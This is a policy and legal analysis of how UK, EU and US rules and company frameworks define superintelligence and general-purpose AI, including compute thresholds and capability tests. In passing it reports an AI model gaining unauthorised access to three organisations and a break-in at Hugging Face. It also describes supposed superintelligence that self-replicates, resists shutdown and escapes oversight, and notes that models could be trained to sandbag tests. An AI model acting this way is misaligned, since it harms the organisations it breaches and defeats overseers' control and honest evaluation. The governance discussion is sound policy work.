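Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short case for a new law. ControlAI had published its draft by the day before Sobel introduced the bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). But an MP can introduce such a bill with only a title and a summary, and Parallel Parliament warns that Parliament may not have received a full text.

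There is therefore good evidence that Sobel's bill uses the draft's definition, but little evidence that the rest of the bill matches the draft. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the definition with "capability" in place of "capabilities". Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, calls the bill the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, while ControlAI's draft is titled the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The details of how the ban would work come from the draft, and Sobel could still change them.

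MPs were due to debate the bill at its second reading on November 13. Sobel's bill isn't among the 22 private members' bills that UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists for that day, so the second reading did not take place as planned. The calendar gives no reason. Bills without government support rarely get much further, because few Fridays are available to debate them and MPs usually reach only the first few on the list. Pinsent Masons and MLex both considered this one unlikely to become law.

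### A definition without intelligence

The draft defines a superintelligent system as AI that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities that protect the country. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A system that could do this to only one of the four would probably meet the definition.

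The definition includes no measure of intelligence. A system that made major discoveries in every science would fall outside it if the system couldn't threaten the state. A narrow program that could shut down the army's communications during an attack might qualify, provided it adapted its behaviour in ways its developers had not fully specified, as the draft's definition of an AI system requires.

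ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier amendment in which Sobel defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system had to be capable of all three, and people could disagree about how much disorder upends international stability. The new definition drops the stability condition and names the institutions that a system would have to defeat or evade.

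Sobel treats superintelligence as an adversary, and told MPs that it would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, similarly argues that such systems would be threat actors in their own right, because they could improve and copy themselves and resist being shut down. Governments already judge hostile states by what their forces could do, so it is natural for a security law to define superintelligence by the harm it could do rather than by how intelligent it is.

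The definition probably excludes a model that helps a terrorist design a virus that could kill many people, because the terrorist, not the model, would be evading the police. It may also cover more than its supporters intend. The ban would bind the government as well as companies, so it might stop the Ministry of Defence from building an autonomous weapon that can defeat a modern army, since that weapon could presumably defeat the British army too.

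### The objection that the ban would come too late

In September 2025, a year before Sobel introduced the bill, a lawyer criticised proposals to ban AGI that defined it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argued that a law has to apply before the harm occurs, and that nobody can identify a banned system in time if the outcome is the only way to recognise it.

The lawyer wanted an AI ban to name dangerous abilities with the precision of arms control limits, such as eight kilograms of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The lawyer also wanted penalties that applied regardless of intent and that companies couldn't treat as a cost of doing business.

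This objection applies to the British definition, though less directly. The draft covers systems that *can* cause serious damage, so a court wouldn't have to wait for the damage. But it would need evidence, and the most convincing evidence would be the damage that the law is meant to prevent. Evaluators can check whether a model breaks into a practice network, but they can't test it against the real army and police. They could run a war game or argue from the model's other abilities, although a defence lawyer could raise doubts about both.

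### Resources, skills and accelerants

ControlAI's answer is to regulate three kinds of precursor, things that would probably appear before superintelligence does.

| Precursor | What it covers | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, meaning the capacity of chips designed for AI | Suppliers record who uses it and report suspicions |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology | Developers take precautions against material improvement |
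| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Intentional work toward it is a crime |

The draft sets no limit on compute. The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for the police and domestic security, would designate suppliers, such as large cloud companies, and each would record its customers' identities, how much compute they received and, as far as it knew, what they wanted it for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of breaking the ban. British banks already report suspected money laundering similarly.

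This makes compute a first filter, which the California report suggested might be its best use. The records would cover compute for both training and running models, so a developer couldn't escape notice by moving work from one to the other.

The four skills are harder to measure. Hacking means gaining unauthorised access to computer systems, and evaluators can test it on practice networks. Manipulation means persuading people to do things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm. Evaluators can't ethically test whether a model can talk volunteers into hurting themselves, so they would have to test milder kinds of persuasion and guess whether the model could manage the harmful kinds.

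The financial skill is the ability to obtain enough money, credit or income to acquire "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". The draft sets no minimum, so a trading program that could earn enough to rent a server might have this skill. High-risk technology includes biological and nuclear weapons, but also "vehicles" that can cause physical harm, which could include an ordinary car. A court would probably exclude most cars, because the technology must also present a substantial risk to public safety or national security.

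Sobel told MPs that superintelligence would be capable of "improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". The rule on accelerants covers self-improvement, but the list of skills does not include self-replication or resistance to shutdown. The Home Secretary could add them with the approval of both Houses of Parliament.

The bill defines an accelerant as an objective, so prosecutors could act before anyone achieved it. The only accelerant it lists is enabling AI to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy". AI has material autonomy if it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. The leading companies already use AI for some of their research, so a court would soon have to decide how much is substantial.

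A person who developed superintelligence, or intentionally worked on an accelerant, could go to prison for life. A company could be liable for £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was more, and the court would have to order the model destroyed.

### Who decides what counts

A model has a precursor skill only if it can use the skill "independently". It still acts independently if a person's involvement is a formality, if the person only supplies resources or follows the system's directions, or if the person lacks meaningful control over the important steps. For example, a hacker who tells a model to break into a company and then leaves it to work alone has not directed the attack. A developer therefore couldn't escape the rule by making someone click a button before each step. But a model that can only assist a skilled criminal doesn't have the skill, even if it makes the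 criminal ten times faster. The draft names no official to decide whether a model acts independently, so in a prosecution the jury would decide after hearing evidence from evaluators.

An improvement in a skill is "material" if someone with expertise in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. The expert is hypothetical, like the "person skilled in the art" whom patent courts imagine when they decide whether an invention is obvious. The Home Secretary could set test methods and thresholds, but a result above the threshold would count only as evidence, so each side in a trial could call its own expert.

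The draft punishes recklessness as well as intent. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would have to show a substantial risk that the developer's work could produce superintelligence or help produce it, and that the developer failed to consider this risk properly, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. The jury would judge what a reasonable person would have done.

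Under the draft, failing to think about the risk could be part of the crime, whereas English criminal law is usually more lenient towards people who never noticed a risk. In 2003, for example, the House of Lords quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, because they hadn't realised that the fire could spread to the building.

Two further rules help the prosecution. The court must presume a substantial risk if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. If the developer failed to take an official precaution, and the failure was connected with the risk, the court treats the developer as reckless unless there is evidence to the contrary. Prosecutors could therefore win without proving that the model came close to threatening the state, so in practice the list of precursor skills would matter more than the definition of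 superintelligence.

This scheme would give the Home Secretary a great deal of power, including the power to write the precautions. Sobel had earlier argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the AI Security Institute should be the regulator. The draft would let the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to another public authority, and the Institute would be an obvious choice because it already tests advanced models.

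### A coding model that gets better at hacking

Suppose a London company trains a new version of its coding model on many programming exercises. In tests, the old version, working alone, broke into 5 of 50 practice networks, and the new one broke into 9 of 50.

The new model has the hacking skill because it gains access by itself. If it could only find security flaws, and an engineer had to work out how to exploit them, it would not have the skill, no matter how many flaws it found.

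The company meant to improve the model's programming and not its hacking, so it hasn't committed the intentional offence, which is the most serious in the bill. It would have committed that offence if it had deliberately taught the model to break into networks, even to help customers fix their security weaknesses. The draft treats work designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill as work toward superintelligence, and a beneficial purpose is no defence.

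Prosecutors could still accuse the coding company of recklessness. Experts would then argue about whether the improvement was material, and both sides could be honest and competent. One expert might call it an 80% increase. Another might reply that chance alone would produce a gap of at least four networks between two equally good models about 30% of the time, or that the four extra networks ran old software that criminals can already break into with free tools.

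If the jury found that the improvement was material, the court would presume a substantial risk, and the company's defence would depend largely on its precautions. The regulations would have to cover filtering the training data, not rewarding the model for hacking, and managing other abilities that might indirectly improve its hacking. A company that had done all this could argue that it had acted reasonably. A company that had broken the rules by leaving hacking manuals in the training data would probably lose.

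It would also owe a fine for breaking the rule itself, but the draft mistakenly attaches this fine to the subsection on the Home Secretary's duty to review the precautions. A manager charged personally could escape conviction by showing that they did not intend to take part in a prohibited activity, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction, without waiting for a trial, if the model's hacking skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. The direction could order the company to stop work or restrict the model for up to six months, even if the company had broken no law. The Home Secretary could renew it after reviewing it and explaining the reasons to Parliament. This is the draft's best answer to the objection about timing, because it lets the Home Secretary act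 on a warning sign.

The example also shows a problem that better drafting may not solve. Practice at programming also improves hacking skill, because both depend on understanding how software works. If the Home Secretary set strict limits on such indirect gains, British companies might have to stop improving their coding models, but loose limits would let hacking skill keep rising. The draft requires precautions in proportion to the risk and a published explanation of why they go no further than necessary, but it leaves the choice between strict and loose limits to the Home Secretary.

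### Improvement from what starting point

Some current models can already hack, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, possessing such a model could be a crime. The British draft is more lenient toward existing models because it restricts only improvements in hacking ability.

The draft could treat new companies more harshly than established ones, because it defines material improvement as an increase in the system's own capacity. A model trained from scratch starts with no hacking skill, so its developer could violate the draft by reaching a level that a rival's product reached long ago. The rival could raise its own model's success rate by one percentage point a month. An expert might not consider any single increase meaningful, but the model would gain 24 points in two years.

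A fixed level would deal with both problems. Parliament could, for example, restrict any training expected to produce a model that can break into half of a standard set of practice networks. Regulators would have to update the networks as defences improved, but developers would know the level at which the restrictions applied.

The rule on accelerants has a different kind of loophole. The drafters specified that "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't count toward control of a skill, but they didn't repeat this for research. A company could let AI plan all its experiments and have an employee approve each plan without reading it. A court might decide that this was not real approval, but the company would have grounds to argue that it was.

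Inspections are harder to game. An inspector could test a system without letting the company watch or keep the detailed results, so the company couldn't train its next model to pass. But outsiders couldn't check the result, and a developer on trial would want to see the test that the prosecution relied on.

By itself, the draft's definition of superintelligence fails on repeatability, and also on timing because nobody can safely test for superintelligence. It does well on risk relevance for loss of control of a system, but badly for misuse by a person. The precursors pass on timing, because suppliers' records and developers' precautions apply before a model is finished. Compute records are repeatable, but judgements about skills are much less so. The draft has clear decision-makers, the Home Secretary and the courts, but its resistance to gaming is mixed.

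### The government's reasons and the supporters' reply

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not back it but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. According to Stan, the government's stated reason was that the bill is not the right approach.

Baroness Lloyd, a minister, had written in November 2025 that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously", but that there was considerable uncertainty about both and that existing rules already applied to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The following month her fellow minister Kanishka Narayan said the AI Security Institute's role was to build evidence about the risks (Parallel Parliament). In January a minister told the Lords that people still disagreed about how to define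 superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Westminster Brief, which publishes parliamentary proceedings.

The bill supplies its own definition of superintelligence, so disagreement about the term's meaning is a weak reason to reject it. The point about existing rules is stronger, since laws against hacking and fraud already apply to people who use AI to hack or defraud. But regulators who oversee AI at the point of use would act too late to prevent a break-in during testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

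Sobel's supporters replied that the danger is too urgent for the government's approach. In a letter dated September 11, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing". According to Stan, the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Sobel had argued in July that the bill would force the government to confront the threat, and that delaying international talks would make it worse.

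The bill's international provisions matter because the ban would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the law might cover some of its projects even if the computers were abroad. But an American company would commit no offence under the bill if it trained a model entirely in Texas, even one able to overpower the British government. ControlAI presents the ban as a first step, and the draft would oblige the government to seek a worldwide prohibition and to hold ministerial meetings about it at least twice a year.

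Other politicians want different legislation. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a comprehensive AI law, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, wanted binding rules on the most powerful systems and an international agreement. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

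Burnham has since moved closer to the supporters' view of the danger. On November 30 he told a committee of senior MPs that AI could soon improve itself "without human direction" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026), which is much the same danger that the draft's rule on automated research addresses. He has also called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A treaty based on that principle would have to define control. Negotiators could start from ControlAI's rule that a person who merely supplies resources or follows a system's directions is not in charge of it.

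## The EU AI Act: generality, training compute and systemic risk

Unlike the American and British bills, the European Union's AI Act is already law. It came into force on August 1, 2024, and regulates general AI without using the term AGI. The Act sets duties for "general-purpose AI models" and stricter ones for those "with systemic risk". A model can belong to either class without matching human performance on any task.

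The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces this part of the Act, published the first draft in April 2021. The draft set duties according to a system's intended purpose, so a program that screened job applicants faced stricter rules than one that recommended films. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could do both. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues recount in commentaries on legal definitions of AI that negotiators argued about general-purpose models until the last minute. The European Parliament wanted public disclosures about all of them. National governments preferred a code of conduct because they feared holding back new European companies. The Commission wanted heavier duties for the most capable models.

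Under the final law, a company that puts any general-purpose model on the market must document it, give information about it to businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk. The developer of any model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

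### When a model counts as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

A company can't easily tell from these words whether the law covers its model. The European Commission decided it could not list every ability a model would need, so it chose a threshold for training compute instead. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on a large amount of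 data takes roughly this much compute.

The guidelines call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and the facts about a model can override the number in exceptional cases. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the numerical criterion because it generates text, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A chess program trained with the same compute isn't general-purpose either. An unusually versatile model would count as general-purpose even if it were trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

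The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. They also don't explain "competently", as Lenhart and colleagues point out. A model that drafts contracts, diagnoses rashes and writes software, but does all three badly, might fall outside the law because of this word. Yet bad medical advice can kill, and incompetence is often a reason to regulate human professionals.

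The generality requirement creates a larger gap. In *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a research note from the 2023 negotiations, Bas warned that narrow models for discovering drugs or finding software flaws can carry serious risks while using less compute. A model that only designed toxins would belong to neither of the Act's general-purpose classes, however much compute its developer used. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but Bas doubted that they would cover narrow models of this kind.

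### How a model comes to have systemic risk

A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition compares a model with other models rather than with people, so nobody has to choose a skilled adult for comparison or decide what counts as most human work. But the comparison does not directly measure danger. If every leading model were harmless, the best of them would still qualify. A model that could help someone attack a power grid might stop qualifying once other models became sufficiently more capable, even though it would be just as useful to the attacker.

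In practice, a model's classification usually depends on its training compute. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The company can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). For example, a company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model on poor data might show that it does much worse than the leading models on standard tests.

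The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. Its criteria include the model's size, training data and compute. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also mentions the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model it has missed.

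The Commission can change the 10^25 figure or add other measures without a new Act, though Parliament or the national governments can object. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows no amendment to these rules as of July 27, 2026. The EU amended other parts of the Act this year. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

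### Counting operations

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, use the standard approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. During training, the computer also works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations.

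For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

This is more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but about a third of the 10^26 threshold in S. 2938, the American bill that would have the government test advanced models. A model trained on the same data would reach the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters and the American one at about 1.1 trillion.

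For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would wrongly put it well above the threshold.

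An auditor can check the answer against the hardware. Bas describes multiplying the combined speed of the chips by the training time and by the share of their maximum speed that the developer achieved, usually 30% to 40%. Suppose a company ran 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 65 days. At 40% of maximum speed, the total is again about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. At 30% it is about 2.7 × 10^25, still more than twice the EU threshold of 10^25.

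Developers can make both estimates before training, so compute passes the timing test. It also passes the repeatability test for auditors who can see the same records. Outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, which matters mostly for models close to the threshold.

### Measuring generality directly

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, asked outside experts whether regulators could assess a model's abilities instead of its compute. In response, Burden and colleagues proposed a method for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, which the Commission has not adopted.

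They began with 14 abilities, drawn partly from the theory of human intelligence behind the AGI Score, and kept the four they thought most relevant:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They acknowledge that another selection would be defensible.

The method uses more than 16,000 questions from existing tests. A language model follows written instructions to rate how much of each ability a question demands. Finding one name in a very long list, for example, demands a lot of attention but little reasoning. Evaluators then give the questions to the model they are assessing and compare its success rates across levels of difficulty. When they measure one ability, they leave out questions that demand more of another, so a model doesn't get a low reasoning score because it couldn't understand the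 wording.

A model's score for an ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If it got 80% of level 3 reasoning questions right, 50% of level 4 and 20% of level 5, its reasoning score would be 4. Unlike a simple percentage, this score doesn't depend on how many easy questions a test includes. The scores also help with prediction. Given one new question that a model will answer correctly and one that it won't, a program trained on such results typically identifies which is which at least 85% of the time.

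Burden and colleagues also want to tie the levels to how hard questions are for people. One person in ten would solve a question at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in a thousand at level 3. They illustrated this with existing human results on tasks such as addition and anagrams. They sorted the questions by how many people had solved them, which let them compare models across very different tasks.

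At higher levels this becomes impractical. Confirming that only one person in 100,000 can solve a question would mean testing about 100,000 people, so evaluators would have to extrapolate from easier questions. They would also have to choose whom to test. The scores that Burden and colleagues give for fifteen language models rest on the difficulty ratings, without this full human calibration. The table shows eight of the fifteen models and whether each would count as general-purpose at three possible thresholds:

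| Model | Average score | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 4.0 | Threshold 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion parameters | 3.68 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32 billion | 4.40 | Yes | Yes | No |
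| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The choice of average made little difference. Even the harmonic mean, which penalises weak areas most, lowered o1's score only from 5.33 to 5.19. The threshold mattered much more, as did the number of abilities in which a model had to reach it. Burden and colleagues think a threshold of 4.0 matches what people intuitively call general-purpose and give GPT-4o as an example, but GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their results. They leave the threshold to the authorities and suggest that a model might have to pass in three of the four areas.

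This is a better measure of generality than compute is, but it doesn't measure danger. A chemistry question about dyes and one about nerve agents would count equally if they demanded the same abilities. Evaluators also need a finished model, and its developer could deliberately train it to do badly on the tests. To prevent that, Burden and colleagues recommend controlled testing with restricted access to the questions.

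### What training compute misses

The scores also show that compute can rank models wrongly. Llama 3.1 is close in size and training data to the 400-billion-parameter model above, so it exceeds the EU threshold for systemic risk. The distilled models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters scored higher than Llama 3.1, although the formula puts the compute for training their base models at about 1.5 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, both below the threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, which gives it much of the larger model's ability without repeating that model's training.

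The Commission's guidelines partly address this problem. Technology's Legal Edge explains that they treat a smaller variant of a general-purpose model as general-purpose too. But the Act requires safety tests only for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

Burden and colleagues found that ability generally rises with compute, but their chart can't be used to set a threshold. Its scale is marked only up to 10^22 FLOP, while the formula printed with it puts the largest Llama model at more than 10^25 FLOP.

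Better algorithms weaken the threshold even without distillation. Bas cites 2023 research that found the compute needed for a given level of language ability halved every 5 to 13 months. At that rate, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after about 17 to 43 months. Lenhart and colleagues add that companies may put effort into staying under the threshold instead of into safety.

The threshold also leaves out computation at the time of use. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored well above GPT-4o, which usually answers at once. Additional training explains some of the difference, but a model can also do better when its user pays for more thinking. If a 400-billion-parameter model wrote a million tokens of reasoning about how to break into a network, it would perform about 8 × 10^17 operations. A thousand such attempts, of which only one might need to succeed, would still use a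 tiny fraction of the model's training compute.

The threshold can also cover too many models. In Bas's list of the largest models of 2023, only GPT-4 exceeded 10^25 FLOP, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. As developers use more compute for training, ordinary models also exceed the threshold, and the Commission has to supervise them along with the most advanced ones.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Bas recommended compute as a starting point because it was measurable and correlated with ability, and because few companies own enough chips to train the largest models. He wanted the threshold kept out of the law's text so that officials could update it, and he expected them to add capability tests when better ones existed. The Commission similarly defends using a compute threshold for general-purpose models as the most suitable approach at present,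 partly because small companies can easily calculate the compute they use.

The systemic-risk rules fit this defence well. A company can win an exemption with evidence that its model is weak, and the Commission can designate a capable model that used little compute, so both decisions draw on more than the compute figure. S. 2938 has no such procedure for individual models, so its compute threshold would have to classify models correctly more often.

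The two corrections are not equally reliable. A company has a strong incentive to tell the Commission when a model above the compute threshold is weak, but no duty to notify it of a dangerous model below the threshold. Officials have to discover such a model before they can designate it, so low training compute is poor evidence that a model is safe. As distillation and longer reasoning spread, the Commission relies more on the scientific panel and its own evaluators to find these models.

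### The Commission's new powers

The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) describes procedural rules from July that let the Commission test models through an API, which outside software uses to send requests to a model. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reports that the new enforcement team had 38 people.

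The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Dozens of companies received them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. The classification therefore already affects what companies have to tell the regulator.

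The EU AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Some of the questions concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and another incident, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had already said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

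It is less clear whether the Act covers the break-ins, and lawyers dispute its reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Companies could argue that the definition excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market, and that the break-ins happened during testing. The Commission could reply that the Act calls on developers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, and that a company can't avoid this duty by calling a dangerous experiment research. That reply is stronger for a model already on sale than for one that nobody outside the laboratory has used.

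The same limit affected GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI's president said in September that the model was AGI, Constantin noted that the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. The compute threshold can identify a model before its training ends, but the official best placed to test it may have to wait for its release. A company that kept its strongest model for internal use might never face such a test.

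As a legal trigger, the threshold for systemic risk does well on timing and, with access to records, on repeatability. It does poorly on risk relevance, and increasingly so. The Commission is the clear decision-maker because it can designate models, release them from the presumption and impose fines, subject to review by the EU's courts. The Act is only partly resistant to gaming, because the Commission can designate a model that stays below 10^25 FLOP only if it learns what the model can do.

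### California, New York and other jurisdictions

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also relies on compute. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A foundation model is a broad model that others can adapt to many tasks. Every developer of a frontier model must publish information about it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

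The version of New York's RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in June 2025 covered models that met both of two thresholds, 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December with agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including a revenue test of $500 million. The act takes effect in January 2027.

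| Rule | Main trigger | Other conditions | A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | The Commission can add models or release them | Presumed to have systemic risk |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs | Also covered costly distilled models | Covered only if distilled from a frontier model |

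The distillation clause addressed the weakness that the small DeepSeek models expose, but it applied only if the larger model was itself above the threshold. The revenue test spares small companies from writing long safety plans, but a company's revenue doesn't show how dangerous its model is. A well-funded start-up with no customers could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and avoid California's heavier duties.

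The laws also cover different harms. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The EU's systemic risks include threats to public health, safety and fundamental rights on a scale that significantly affects the EU market. The EU definition is broader but vaguer. Lenhart and colleagues note that the risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, yet older and simpler systems already discriminate and mislead people, so lawyers can argue about whether those harms count.

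Few other governments use thresholds. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen countries without a frontier AI developer, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Of the 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals it collects on general-purpose AI, 59 (58%) don't define the term or any close equivalent. Binding laws, where a definition matters most, are the most likely to lack one (15 of 20).

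Just over two thirds of the 52 definitions in the other documents list the kinds of content a model produces, such as text, images or audio, and don't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Such a definition can work for a rule about labelling fake videos. It is much less useful for a rule about hacking, because a model that can write only short poems and one that can write working attack software both produce text.

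Schwab and colleagues compared the definitions with six features of general-purpose AI, including scale, breadth of tasks and potential impact. Only the EU's definitions covered all six, which they acknowledge is partly because they drew the features in part from the EU Act. Their finding about what triggers the definitions is less open to this objection. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition, and in fifteen of those a company has to judge whether a written description fits its model. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability trigger and let officials designate a model.

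## Company thresholds for dangerous capabilities and automated AI research

California's SB 53 makes the largest AI developers publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had some. Each company's safety framework lists a few things a model might be able to do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions the company will take once a model can do them, whether or not the model counts as AGI.

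Schuett and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from red lines. A company that takes adequate precautions may keep using a model that has crossed a capability threshold, but a red line marks an ability that no precaution would make acceptable. The companies mostly use capability thresholds.

### Three thresholds and what they trigger

The thresholds below, one from each company, come from the 2025 versions of their frameworks.

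| Danger | Threshold | What the company then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons (Anthropic) | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it | Protect the model against theft and misuse |
| Cyberattacks (OpenAI's "critical" level) | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance | Apply safeguards during development, not just at release |
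| AI research (Google DeepMind) | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Guard the model very closely and make a case for its safety before release or large-scale internal use |

Anthropic first applied its stricter protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model could help someone build a weapon. It took this precaution without having established that the model could do so, whereas a criminal court applying the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would give the developer the benefit of the doubt.

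According to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence on August 7 that the model might have reached OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved most of it to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline. The threshold slowed work on the model that seemed dangerous and left the total amount of training almost unchanged. That is reasonable for a safety precaution, but it would disappoint a regulator who hoped to slow AI development as a whole.

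### Danger before AGI

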